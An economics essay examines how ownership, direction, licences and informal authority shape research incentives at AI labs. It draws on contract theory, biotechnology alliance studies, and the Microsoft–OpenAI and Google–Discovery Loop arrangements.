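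Unlike in a university, the founders of an independent AI lab can direct its researchers just as an acquirer can, and its investors may want them to. The model therefore supports directing late-stage work but doesn't settle whether the founders or an acquirer should direct it. Aghion and colleagues mention an argument by Hart and Holmstrom that a specialised firm can pay less than a conglomerate because it is more committed to its employees' goals. If that is right, an independent lab gives researchers less freedom than a university but more than a conglomerate, and selling it to a conglomerate would reduce that freedom.

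### What freedom costs

In the example, a directed scientist earns three times as much as a free one, but the real gap seems to be much smaller. Aghion and colleagues rely on a study by Scott Stern, who compared the different job offers each new biology PhD received. Jobs that let them pursue their own research or encouraged them to publish paid roughly 20–30% less.

A gap of that size makes freedom hard to justify on cost. A free scientist who earns 1 and takes the practical approach half the time costs 2 per useful attempt, while a directed scientist who earns 25% more costs 1.25. At those costs, direction is better at every stage worth paying for. Freedom could be better at some stage only if free scientists chose the practical approach more than 80% of the time.

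Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's figure understates the value of freedom because it covers only people who were willing to consider both kinds of job, and some scientists might refuse direction at any wage. Companies also have to pay the supervisors who direct the work. The first point matters more to an acquirer, because a few researchers who refuse to be directed could be the ones who made the lab worth buying.

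The cost of chips, which the model leaves out, strengthens the case for direction, because free researchers use chips even when they work on the alternative approach. Suppose, as before, that the wage per attempt is 1 for a free researcher and 3 for a directed one, and that every attempt also needs chips that cost 2. A free researcher needs two attempts on average to produce a useful one, so a useful attempt costs 6, compared with 5 for a directed researcher. At these wages, direction is cheaper when the chips for each attempt cost more than the free researcher's wage. When a training run costs far more than the people working on it, saving on salaries is a poor reason to let them choose the run. The argument is weaker for ideas that a researcher can test on a few chips.

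### Moving money and people to the best project

An acquirer with several research teams can also move resources from one to another. Stein (1995), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, calls this winner-picking. Suppose two labs can each borrow enough for one large training run, and one lab has a much better idea. A common owner can borrow against both labs and give the better one two runs. A bank that lent to the labs separately couldn't do this, because the lab it refused would go to another bank. Google could merge the AI labs Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023 because it owned both.

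Winner-picking can create value even if the owner raises no more money than the labs could have raised alone. Stein's model implies that winner-picking may work better in a company with a narrow range of businesses, because headquarters only has to rank its projects, and similar projects are easier to compare.

*Internal Versus External Capital Markets* (Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein, 1994) explains why owners also have more reason than lenders to learn about a project. An owner who notices a possible improvement can carry it out, while a lender can only suggest it and may have to share the gain with the manager who decides. Suppose a cloud company's engineers could spend 6 to find a change to the lab's code that would save 10. The company would look for the change if it owned the lab and kept the full 10, but not if it were a partner that received only 5.

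When a project fails, an owner can combine what is left with its other work, while an outside financier has to sell the assets and may not get their full value. The owner's advantage is less important for chips, since anyone can find them a new user in an active rental market, but it still matters for code, data and teams that know how to work together.

Gertner and colleagues also take into account Grossman and Hart's point that managers have less reason to build up assets they don't control. In an AI lab, a team might put less care into code that another team could take next month.

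Headquarters may also fund the wrong projects. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, argue that companies tend to spend too much on some divisions and too little on others. In their model, managers of weak divisions put more effort into finding other jobs, so the chief executive has to offer them something to stay. Cash would do the least harm, but a chief executive spending shareholders' money may prefer to offer a larger budget. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving chips to a team whose leader might leave rather than to the team with the best idea. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey of finance chiefs, found that even companies that actively move money between divisions tend to give them fairly equal shares.

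An AI lab with excellent prospects could also lose funding if its owner's main business had a poor year. The economist Owen Lamont found that when oil prices fell, oil companies cut investment in all their divisions, including chemical businesses that benefit from cheap oil.

Innovation seems to fare better when the acquirer's business is related to the lab's. Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, found that the novelty of acquired firms' research fell by about 60% after mergers between unrelated businesses but did not change in this way after mergers between related ones. The fall was larger when the acquirer already moved money actively between divisions, which counts against the winner-picking argument. Koh, Wang and You (2020) found that conglomerates got more innovation from their research spending than single-business firms did, especially when their divisions used related technology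 or when senior executives coordinated the research. These findings favour an acquirer that already trains AI models over one that only wants to use them. But a purchase by an acquirer that trains models also leaves researchers with fewer competing employers.

### Keeping ideas from rivals

An owner can decide what a lab publishes. Aghion and colleagues describe a model by Thomas Hellmann and Enrico Perotti in which an idea needs a second step before it is worth anything. Open discussion in a university makes it more likely that someone will find that step, but also that someone will steal the idea. A company can limit who hears about the idea and record who had it.

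Common ownership also gives a lab less reason to hide its methods from its chip supplier, so the two can plan the next model and the next chip together. This benefit could be large, because chip designers must start work long before they can see the models that will run on their chips. But keeping those methods secret from competitors depends on staff loyalty, and if the sale leads researchers to leave for rivals, more may leak than before.

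### Early-stage or late-stage research

If direction suits late-stage work, the case for directing a frontier lab depends on whether its research is late-stage. A lab preparing a new version of a model it already sells is doing such research, since it knows roughly what to build and has customers waiting. Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab led by David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, seems to be much further from a product. According to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026), the lab plans to build "superlearners" as an alternative to large language models, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

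Many projects are harder to classify. In the model, everyone knows how many stages remain and what the product will be worth, but in AI research, people often learn that an idea was close to a product only after someone has sold the product.

In the two-stage example, this uncertainty favours direction, because directing a first-stage project by mistake costs only 0.3, while leaving a last-stage project free by mistake costs 8. A company that can't tell which kind of project it has should direct it unless it is more than 96% sure that the project is at the first stage. A more valuable product also favours direction. If the product were worth more than 115 instead of 100, the company should direct both stages. So if an acquirer could earn more from an idea than the lab could, it has reason to start directing the work sooner.

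In these calculations, the alternative approach is worth nothing. Aghion and colleagues also consider that it might lead to new lines of research. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of opening a line worth 20. A free scientist takes it half the time, so it adds 1 to the value of a free project at either stage. The company should now leave the project free if it is more than about 84% sure that the project is at the first stage. If the new line were worth 200, a free project would be worth more than a directed one even at the last stage, at 19 compared with 17.

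The company in the model ignores such lines of research even when they are valuable, because they are too far from a product to cover its higher wages. Aghion and colleagues also assume that it can't sell them to a university for close to their full value. As evidence that companies develop ideas narrowly, they cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its main line of business. They admit that this is hardly a sharp test of their theory. It is also weak evidence against acquisition, because the firms began as independent start-ups and still kept to their original plans.

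The case for direction depends on how many of a lab's best results come from work that nobody planned. This is hard for managers to estimate. They can see how much a researcher's unplanned work delayed the next model, but if they forbid such work, they never find out what it would have produced.

### Both kinds of research in one lab

An employer can choose a middle course between complete freedom and complete control. Aghion and colleagues show that a small bonus can work well in early-stage research. Suppose scientists who dislike the practical approach are equally likely to need 1 or 7 in extra pay to accept it, so the average is still 4. A bonus of 1 persuades only those who mind it less. Scientists then take the practical approach 75% of the time, and their pay averages 1.25.

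With this bonus, the first stage is worth 1.3, compared with 0.7 for a completely free scientist and 0.4 for a directed one. The last stage is worth 13.75, still less than the 17 it is worth when the scientist is directed. A single lab could therefore give small rewards for useful early work and direct the work that is close to a product. Aghion and colleagues note that tying the bonus so closely to the choice of approach makes the best possible case for the bonus. Real rewards, such as prizes and citations, are tied much more loosely to commercial value.

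According to Aghion and colleagues, 3M and Google apparently let certain employees spend one day a week on their own research. Their explanation is that a manager needs to put in effort to understand a project well enough to direct it, and that this effort is worth more when a product is close. Under one plausible assumption about how much effort is needed, the manager in the two-stage example would learn enough to step in half the time at the last stage, but only about 5% of the time at the first.

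Researchers in such a company have freedom because their manager isn't paying attention, and they can lose it when the manager takes an interest. Aghion and colleagues point out that the company agrees on pay before the manager decides how closely to look at the research, so managers interfere in early research more than is best even for the company.

Winner-picking makes it still harder for the owner to keep a promise of freedom. In the example, the last-stage project is worth 17 and the first-stage project 0.7, so if chips are scarce, the owner will take them from the first-stage project. Researchers who expect the owner to move them to the last-stage project will ask for the directed wage of 3 from the start. If the owner pays that wage to a scientist who is left free, the first stage loses 1.3 instead of gaining 0.7.

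## The case for dividing control between a lab and its corporate partner

A contract can give some rights over research to the lab and others to its corporate partner. In the earlier example, a training method and a data centre each cost 60 and were each worth 100 in joint use. An independent lab developed the method, but the cloud company didn't build the data centre. When the company bought the lab, it built the data centre, but the lab didn't develop the method. Suppose the lab stays independent and owns whatever it invents next, but gives the company a permanent licence to run its existing models. If talks over the data centre fail, the company can still earn 40 by running those models there. It therefore expects 40 + 30 = 70 from the data centre and builds it. The lab still expects 70 from the new method, so it develops the method too.

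The company needed some protection before it would build, but it didn't need to own the lab.

Aghion and Tirole apply similar reasoning to research that may lead to several kinds of invention. Each side should own the kinds that depend more on its own contribution. To illustrate with the simplified formulas used earlier, suppose a lab and its partner might produce both a training method and a chip design. The lab's effort contributes more to the training method (*a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.4), and these values are swapped for the chip design.

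| Owner | Surplus from the training method | Surplus from the chip design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab owns both | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Partner owns both | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Lab owns the method, partner owns the design | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Dividing the rights produces the largest surplus and is also easier to agree on. The partner expects a payoff of 0.49 if it owns both inventions, 0.36 if the lab owns both and 0.63 if they divide them. It would demand payment before leaving both to the lab, but would accept the division without payment. So even a lab with no money could keep the inventions that depend most on its researchers.

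This works only if the two sides can describe the kinds of invention in advance and tell them apart afterwards. The lab's researchers also have a reason to use the partner's chips for work that the lab will own. According to Lerner and Malmendier (2005), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, drug companies similarly worry that the biotechnology firms they fund may use the money to subsidise other projects, or quietly replace one project with another.

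### Money from a third party

Aghion and Tirole also give a reason for cofinancing, in which a third party provides part of the money. In the earlier example, the lab and the partner were equally useful, and no outside investor could pay the partner enough to give up ownership. An investor can do so if the lab's contribution matters somewhat more.

Suppose *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.6. The partner expects 0.18 if it owns the invention. If the lab owns the invention and an investor buys 40% of the lab, the researchers work less than they would as sole owners, and the partner expects only 0.12. The partner therefore wants about 0.06 to give up ownership. The investor's stake is worth slightly more than that, so the deal can happen. The surplus is then 0.26, compared with 0.18 if the partner owned the invention and 0.32 if the lab owned it without needing an investor.

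With these formulas, however, an investor changes who gets ownership only when *a* is between about 1.14*b* and 1.22*b*. Below that range the stake doesn't raise enough money, and above it the partner would leave ownership with the lab even without an investor. Cofinancing also has a simpler use. When the lab needs cash for salaries and rented chips, another source of money lets it refuse a partner's worst terms.

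### Protecting a project from its parent company

Winner-picking, in which an owner moves chips to its most promising project, can be efficient once the researchers have done their work, but it gives them less reason to do that work.

Suppose a project inside a large company is worth 20 if its researchers make an extra effort and 5 if they don't. The effort costs them 2, and they gain 3 in bonuses and credit if the project keeps its chips. Another product could earn 24 with the same chips half the time and 8 the rest of the time. The company decides where the chips go after the researchers have decided whether to make the effort. Even if they make it, they will lose the chips half the time, so they expect to gain only 1.5, which is less than the 2 it costs them, and they don't make it. The project is then worth only 5, the other product always gets the chips, and the company earns 16 on average.

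Suppose the project belongs to a separate firm with an enforceable contract for the chips. The researchers expect 3 and make the effort, so the project is worth 18 after subtracting its cost. If the other product turns out to be worth 24, the company can still offer to buy the chips back. As long as the researchers share in that payment, they lose nothing by making the effort, and the average value rises to 20.

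Robinson (2008), in *Strategic Alliances and the Boundaries of the Firm*, uses this kind of argument to explain why companies form alliances, which are long-term contracts between legally separate organisations to share the costs and benefits of an activity. Headquarters can't commit in advance to how it will divide capital among its own projects, but a contract with another firm can provide that commitment.

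The commitment is only as strong as the contract, though. In May 1992 the drug company Eli Lilly formed an alliance with Repligen, a small biotechnology firm, to develop a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *Supplemental Materials for "The Control of Technology Alliances"*, report that Repligen had its leading candidate in human trials within 13 months. Lilly extended the project in June 1995 but pulled out three months later, citing shifting internal priorities. Repligen's legal independence did not stop Lilly from abandoning the project, as a parent company might have. A lab that wants Robinson's kind of protection has to bargain for a long commitment and limits on the partner's right to leave.

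### How biotechnology firms divide control

Lerner and Merges identified 25 rights that a funder might obtain, and checked who held them in 200 biotechnology alliances from 1980 to 1995. The rights include managing clinical trials, manufacturing the drug, ending the agreement without cause and blocking publications. Funders usually got some of these rights without others, and only ten of the 300 possible pairs regularly appeared together. Among alliances where the funder managed clinical trials, it could delay publications in 39% and block them in 22%, but it owned the research firm's core technology in only 6%.

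The alliance between Repligen and Lilly is an example of dividing control according to each side's skills. Repligen had a great deal of control over developing the main drug, and Lilly controlled marketing, in which Repligen had little experience. Repligen also kept the right to manufacture the drug, but had to accept a lower royalty in return. It expected to make up some of the difference by selling the drug to Lilly for more than it cost to make.

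A research firm that is nearly bankrupt can't bargain for a division of control. When ALZA, a drug-delivery company, formed an alliance with Ciba-Geigy in January 1978, it had little more than $1 million in the bank and was losing $2 million a month. Ciba-Geigy obtained eight of the eleven board seats, 80% of the votes and the power to block other alliances. ImmuLogic, a firm working on allergy drugs, avoided this position in 1991 by selling shares to the public before it negotiated an alliance. Seven months later it signed an alliance that gave it an equal part in planning American marketing.

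The larger sample supports the claim that a research firm's finances affect how much control it gives up, but the effect is modest. According to the regressions in the supplement, a research firm with almost no equity (assets minus debts) gave its funder about ten of the 25 rights, and about one fewer for each extra $100 million of equity. The research firm's equity, its patents and the state of the stock market together explained only about 5% of the variation between contracts.

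Research firms with more patents gave up more rights if they had little money, but fewer if they were richer. Lerner and Merges conclude that this doesn't seem to fit Aghion and Tirole's model, and that it raises doubts about whether the contracts maximise the two sides' joint value. A funder may demand more rights when a firm with good technology badly needs cash.

### How the alliances turned out

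Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, followed 200 biotechnology alliances to see whether the division of control affected their results. When investors' demand for biotechnology shares is low, small firms appear to rely more on large partners to fund their research. In the working-paper version, Lerner and Tsai (2000) found that alliances that gave the large partner most of the control when share finance was scarce were significantly less successful than the others. Partners in these alliances were also unusually likely to renegotiate them if the market recovered.

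This is some of the best evidence for Aghion and Tirole's prediction that firms short of cash may give up control they should keep. Weak projects could also explain part of the result, because firms with poor prospects are the most likely to accept harsh terms in a bad year. But the renegotiations are harder to explain this way. A partner doesn't have to reopen a contract when share prices rise, so its willingness to do so suggests that both sides expected to gain.

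The study compares one kind of lopsided contract with all others, including contracts from good years that gave most of the control to the partner, so it doesn't show that a particular division of control is best.

Alliances, which are contracts for a specific project, may also do better than buying shares in the research firm. *Financial Contracting for Innovation* (Fitzgerald, 2019) matched similar clinical trials and found that alliances raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points, a relative increase of about a third, compared with either corporate or independent venture capital. Matching reduces the risk that the difference arose because partners picked better projects, but partners may have chosen using information about a drug that isn't in the data.

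### Control that depends on results

The two sides can also agree to transfer control if a specified event occurs. In *Designing Alliance Contracts*, Elfenbein and Lerner (2003) describe a model by the economist Wouter Dessein that explains why a research firm might offer this. The firm knows more than its partner about the quality of its work, and it can offer the partner control if the project performs badly on some agreed measure. A good firm expects to do well, so it risks much less by making this offer than a bad firm would. The partner can therefore learn something about the quality of the firm's work from its willingness to make the offer.

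Elfenbein and Lerner looked for such terms in more than 100 alliances formed by internet portals, websites such as Yahoo that gathered links, news and services in one place. Contracts in younger parts of the industry, where the future was harder to predict, contained more of these conditional rights. In *Exclusivity, contingent control rights, and the design of internet portal alliances*, Elfenbein and Lerner (2012) later found that a portal's partner was more likely to receive them if the contract barred it from working with other portals. A firm that has given up its alternatives is more vulnerable to hold-up, so it has more reason to ask for this protection.

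*Ownership and control rights in Internet portal alliances, 1995-1999*, by Elfenbein and Lerner, also supports the broader theory. Its findings fit Grossman and Hart's account of ownership and support Aghion and Tirole's prediction about firms with little money and bargaining power. But ownership and control did not always go to the same side, and an earlier version, *Links and Hyperlinks* (2001), describes this pattern as more complex than Elfenbein and Lerner had expected from the theory. The portal contracts mostly covered advertising, content and online services, so they are better evidence about bargaining than about research.

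### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it invested $1 billion in July 2019. Groza's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* describes how the companies later loosened this arrangement. In June 2024 Microsoft allowed OpenAI to use Oracle's data centres, and some commentators argued that it agreed only under pressure from its own investors. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to go to Microsoft before looking elsewhere.

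*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) set out a much broader agreement that October. Several of its terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement in April 2026. Azure, in the table below, is Microsoft's cloud business.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
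|---|---|---|
| Shares | Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |
| Models and products | Microsoft has a licence until 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | The licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Microsoft has rights until 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if that is sooner | No change announced |
| Supply of computing power | OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains the main cloud partner |
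| Sales through other clouds | Outside developers can reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, with an exception for US national security customers | OpenAI can sell everything on any cloud, but products normally appear on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | The same percentage until 2030, up to a cap |

The October agreement also let Microsoft develop AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power that were far above what the leading models then required. OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies and to release some models for anyone to download.

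Between these two agreements, Microsoft and OpenAI had to work out how the first one applied to a deal with Amazon. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy computing capacity based on Amazon's own chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not go to court. In a joint statement that February, OpenAI and Microsoft said their terms had not changed, and that Azure would still host any "stateless" access to OpenAI's models arising from the Amazon deal (OpenAI, 2026). In stateless access, the model answers each request without keeping a record of earlier ones. The statement left open what would happen to services that do keep a record. Two months later, the companies dropped the restriction.

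In April Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models. The Decoder puts that share at 20%.

### Replacing AGI with a date

The AGI terms were a form of conditional control, because a technical event would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. Such a condition works best when both sides can easily check whether the event has happened. AGI is a poor choice because experts disagree about what would count, and a declaration could move a lot of money from one company to the other. The October agreement tried to solve this by requiring an independent panel to verify OpenAI's declaration.

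The April amendment made the payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress. Willison (2026), who compared the companies' successive statements, took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. A date is easier to enforce than that clause. Under the old terms, OpenAI could also gain from reaching AGI early, or from persuading a panel that it had, even if another line of research was more valuable. But a date stays fixed however the research goes, so if OpenAI makes its most important discovery in 2031, the licence will still cover any model or product that uses it.

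### How much a licence takes from the lab

The licence in the opening example covered only existing models, so it did not change the researchers' incentives. Microsoft's licence also covers the models and products that OpenAI will make until 2032.

Suppose the cloud company's licence includes the new training method. If talks fail, the company can now earn 40 from the method with its own staff. If the licence is exclusive and the lab can't take the method to another supplier, the lab expects only 30. If the licence is non-exclusive, the lab can earn 40 elsewhere and expects 40 + 10 = 50. In both cases, the lab expects less than the cost of 60, so it doesn't develop the method, even though it would still own the method.

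On this reasoning, the April amendment partly restored OpenAI's incentives. The example probably exaggerates the loss, because OpenAI has a large business of its own and doesn't depend on Microsoft to sell everything it invents. Microsoft also provided money and computing power in exchange for its rights, and without that support some of the research might not have happened. Still, a broad licence to future work can leave a lab with much less than its legal ownership suggests.

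The separate limit on research methods only partly protects OpenAI. It covers the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, and models meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft keeps its rights to the design and weights of other models, and to the code for adapting and running them. After 2030, Microsoft may have OpenAI's latest released model without the right to OpenAI's latest methods for training the next one. That would matter most if Microsoft wanted to build its own models, and Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reports that it is already doing so.

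### Hold-up in both directions

Divided control protects each side from some kinds of hold-up but leaves both exposed to others. While Microsoft was its only cloud provider, OpenAI needed permission to get more chips from anyone else. Microsoft, meanwhile, was building data centres and products around models it didn't control. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes how dependent Microsoft had become on OpenAI by August. Bishop reports that Microsoft now gets more revenue from OpenAI than from either Xbox or search and advertising.

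Both companies have responded by looking for alternatives to each other. OpenAI has arranged computing power from Oracle and Amazon, and Microsoft is training models that compete with OpenAI's. In Grossman and Hart's terms, some of this spending improves a company's fallback without adding to what the two can produce together. A single owner would have less reason to pay for it. The spending still has some benefits, since Microsoft's models might prove better for some purposes and researchers gain another possible employer.

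The history also resembles that of the biotechnology alliances whose partners renegotiated when financing became easier to get. OpenAI accepted an exclusive supplier when it had few other ways to pay for large training runs. As other companies offered it money and chips, it won back rights one by one. A single case can't confirm the theory, but it suggests that the first contract between a young lab and a large partner is a poor predictor of who will hold control several years later.

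### Alphabet's rights over Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop began with stronger bargaining power than most young labs. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat founded it with Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who were also leading AI researchers at Google. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly met the founders several times to try to persuade them to stay (Liu, 2026, *Unemployed for Only One Second*, in Chinese). After they decided to leave, Google became an investor and supplier.

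Alphabet did not disclose the size of its stake in Discovery Loop. According to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, Google will provide the company's computing power for its first year, and Radical Ventures, one of the two lead investors, has a board seat. In the memo that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff, Pichai mentioned working together on a research framework for machine-learning systems. The memo doesn't mention a licence for Google to use Discovery Loop's inventions.

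If there is no such licence, Discovery Loop's researchers can expect to gain more from a new training method than they could under terms like Microsoft's with OpenAI, but they still depend on Google for chips. If the company's code runs well only on Google's hardware, Google could ask for better terms when the first year ends. With money from several investors, Discovery Loop can probably afford to adapt its code to other suppliers' chips, but that work would take time away from research.

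Shortly after leaving Google, Dean was asked at Stanford what he could do outside the company that he couldn't do inside. Liu reports that his first answer was focus, because everyone in a small company can work towards one goal without the distractions of a large organisation. Dean also said that a small team with enough money can now rent the computing power that once only companies such as Google had.

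Another reason he gave, to *The New York Times*, was that the new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns.

Dean was describing the right to choose what to work on, not the incentive in Aghion and Tirole's model, where researchers work harder because they can keep more of the money. A founder has good reasons to be polite about a former employer that is also an investor, so his answers may leave things out. But if he meant them, a larger bonus from Google would not have been a good substitute for control.

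### What partners learn from each other

The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report of January 2025 examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had obtained shares, a portion of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to have exclusive use of the lab's work. The labs also had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. A lab can't use that money to switch suppliers, so it adds less to the lab's bargaining power than the same amount without conditions. Anthropic does have the advantage of two cloud partners, because it can turn to one if the other asks for too much.

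The report also warned, as Groza notes, that these partnerships can give the partners sensitive technical and business information that other companies don't have. This may be a bigger problem than hold-up. In *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) found that the alliance managers they talked to emphasized spillovers, the effects of a shared project on each side's other business, more than hold-up.

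A partner that trains its own models can benefit from learning about a lab's failed experiments, even without copying any code. A contract can forbid the partner from using this knowledge, but the lab would find it hard to prove that the partner's engineers had avoided an approach because of something they heard in a meeting. This gives an independent lab another reason to keep its methods from its chip supplier.

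## The case that day-to-day authority matters more than ownership

Jeff Dean founded a company to get more say over what he worked on. But many researchers have a good deal of say without owning anything, because the people who could overrule them don't know enough about the work to do so. On this view, researchers' incentives depend on who actually makes the decisions, so the sale of a lab changes those incentives only if it changes who decides.

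### How an uninformed owner encourages effort

Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled this idea in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, three years after their model of lab ownership. An owner and a researcher must choose one of several projects that look alike at first. Each can investigate, which reveals either what every project is worth or nothing. An owner who learns nothing approves whatever the researcher proposes, because a blind choice could turn out very badly. The researcher then has real authority, although the owner still has formal authority. An owner who learns what the projects are worth picks the one it prefers.

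Suppose the owner is informed half the time. The researcher gains 0.8 from her favourite project, in enjoyment, reputation or experience, and 0.4 from the owner's favourite. An investigation with a chance *e* of success takes *e*²/2 in effort, so her best choice of *e* equals the average amount she gains by being informed.

| | Owner can overrule her | She has the formal right to decide |
|---|---|---|
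| Her gain from being informed when the owner is informed too | 0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Her gain from being informed when the owner is not | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average gain, and so her effort | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the paper's notation, *E* is the chance that the owner is informed, *b* is what the researcher gains from her favourite project, and *β* is the fraction of *b* that she gets from the owner's favourite. Then

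effort if the owner can overrule her = (1 − *E*) × *b* = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

effort if she has the right to decide = (1 − *β* × *E*) × *b* = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6

The formal right to decide matters only when both the researcher and the owner are informed, because an uninformed owner goes along with the researcher's choice anyway. If the owner were informed only a fifth of the time, the researcher's effort would be 0.64 even though the owner could overrule her, compared with 0.6 when she has the formal right but the owner is better informed. In this model, having a less informed owner can raise a researcher's effort more than having the legal right to decide.

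In the full model, the owner also chooses how hard to investigate. Suppose the owner's favourite project is worth 1 to it, the researcher's favourite is worth half that to it on average, and a chance *E* of being informed reduces its payoff by 0.8*E*². An owner that can overrule the researcher then chooses to be informed half the time, as in the table. If the researcher has the right to decide, the owner has less use for what it learns, so it is informed only a sixth of the time. Her effort then rises to 0.73. Her net gain rises from 0.28 to 0.34, while the owner's falls from 0.40 to 0.39. The owner will therefore give up the right to overrule her only if she accepts slightly lower pay.

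Ownership still matters, because an owner that can act on information has more reason to gather it. Gertner and colleagues counted this as an advantage of acquisition, but Aghion and Tirole show that such monitoring can also discourage the people whose work the owner checks.

### What keeps an owner uninformed

An owner with many projects has little time for each. Aghion and Tirole find that the best size for an organisation always leaves its head overloaded, with more subordinates than would be ideal if their number did not affect their effort. Subordinates would not believe a head with free time who promised not to interfere, but they have more reason to believe one who has too much to do.

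A lab inside a conglomerate may therefore have considerable real authority while AI is a small part of the company, and lose it when AI becomes the main business. Aghion and Tirole expect owners to keep control of the activities they know best, which implies that an acquirer that already trains AI models will overrule a lab more often than one that doesn't. Seru's evidence on mergers favoured acquirers in related businesses, but on this argument those acquirers are also the most able to interfere.

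Dispersed ownership usually gives researchers more say over their work. If ten investors share a lab's profits equally, each gets a tenth of the benefit from checking on a project, so each has less reason to do it. If a brief look takes almost no effort, though, ten investors may still notice more between them than one would. Urgency also helps researchers. When a product will soon be out of date, a long review uses up too much of its useful life, so the owner is more likely to approve the proposal as it stands. AI models go out of date quickly, but the same pressure may leave researchers no time to propose anything that takes years.

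Good measures of performance have a similar effect, because an owner that can pay for results needs to check less. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but closely supervised aircraft engines and medical equipment, whose results were harder to measure. Holmström's argument about uncertain research likewise suggests that an owner would supervise an AI lab closely.

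Researchers can also keep the owner uninformed on purpose. In the example, the researcher gets 0.4 on average if the owner is informed. If the owner is uninformed, she gets 0.8 when she has found her favourite project, which happens 40% of the time, so her average is 0.32. She therefore gains by helping the owner understand the work. If the owner's favourite project were worth only 0.24 to her, she would do better to tell the owner as little as possible. Common ownership should make it easier for a lab and a chip team to share plans, but not if the lab's researchers expect the owner to use what they tell it against them.

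### Autonomy on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner can permanently give a researcher the right to make a decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that this is impossible inside a firm, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The boss can only lend authority, by promising not to interfere. No court will enforce that promise, so it lasts only as long as keeping it is worth more to the boss than breaking it.

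To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that researchers who trust the owner produce ideas worth 10 a year more to it than researchers who expect interference. If the owner overrules them once, it loses their trust for good. The owner should keep its promise if

gain from overruling once ≤ yearly value of trust / discount rate

where the discount rate measures how much less the owner cares about next year than about this one. At a rate of 25%, trust is worth 10/0.25 = 40, so the owner will put up with a project even if it could gain 30 by moving the researchers to something else.

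A crisis can change this even if everyone was sincere. If the owner badly needs results this year, or doubts that the lab will still exist in a few years, its discount rate might rise to 50%. Trust is then worth only 20, so the owner takes the 30. A strong new rival can have the same effect by raising the owner's gain from moving the lab's researchers onto a product. If the researchers invent something and taking control of it is worth 100, the owner will break its promise even in a good year.

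Researchers can work this out too. They may expect to keep their freedom on ordinary projects but lose it when they have their best idea, which is the one the owner most wants them to look for. In the earlier example, a researcher who thought the owner had an even chance of keeping the promise would put in an effort of 0.5, halfway between the two results in the table.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient owner who deals with many researchers can earn a reputation for overruling them only when a great deal is at stake. This may be better for the owner than interfering constantly or never. At a frontier lab, such an owner would let researchers run small experiments as they chose but might overrule them on large training runs.

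Google's assurances to DeepMind, like those that older companies gave their laboratories, were promises of this kind. But the founder of an independent lab can also overrule its researchers, so a sale only changes who has that power. A founder whose whole company depends on its researchers has more to lose by breaking their trust than a conglomerate with other sources of income. But the conglomerate is less likely to run short of money and break its promises as a result.

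### Power that comes from access

Researchers also have power if they can leave and take much of a lab's value with them. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that access to a scarce resource can motivate people better than owning it. Their first reason is that access gives power only to people who make the right investment. Access to a lab's code is worth little to a researcher until she has learned to work with it. An owner of the code would have power without learning anything, because she could refuse to let others use it.

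The second reason is that ownership can discourage people from specialising. A researcher who owned the training code might keep it general enough to sell to any company instead of adapting it to the chips she works with. If she only has access to the code, she can't sell it, so she doesn't have that reason to keep it general. On this account, an acquirer could own everything and still give researchers a strong incentive by choosing who works with what, whereas Hart and Moore treated ownership as the main way to protect an investment.

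A later article by Rajan and Zingales, *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, describes how owners can lose power in this way. Institutional investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi worried about its direction and tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. Saatchi left, and many key executives and some important clients went too. They were used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

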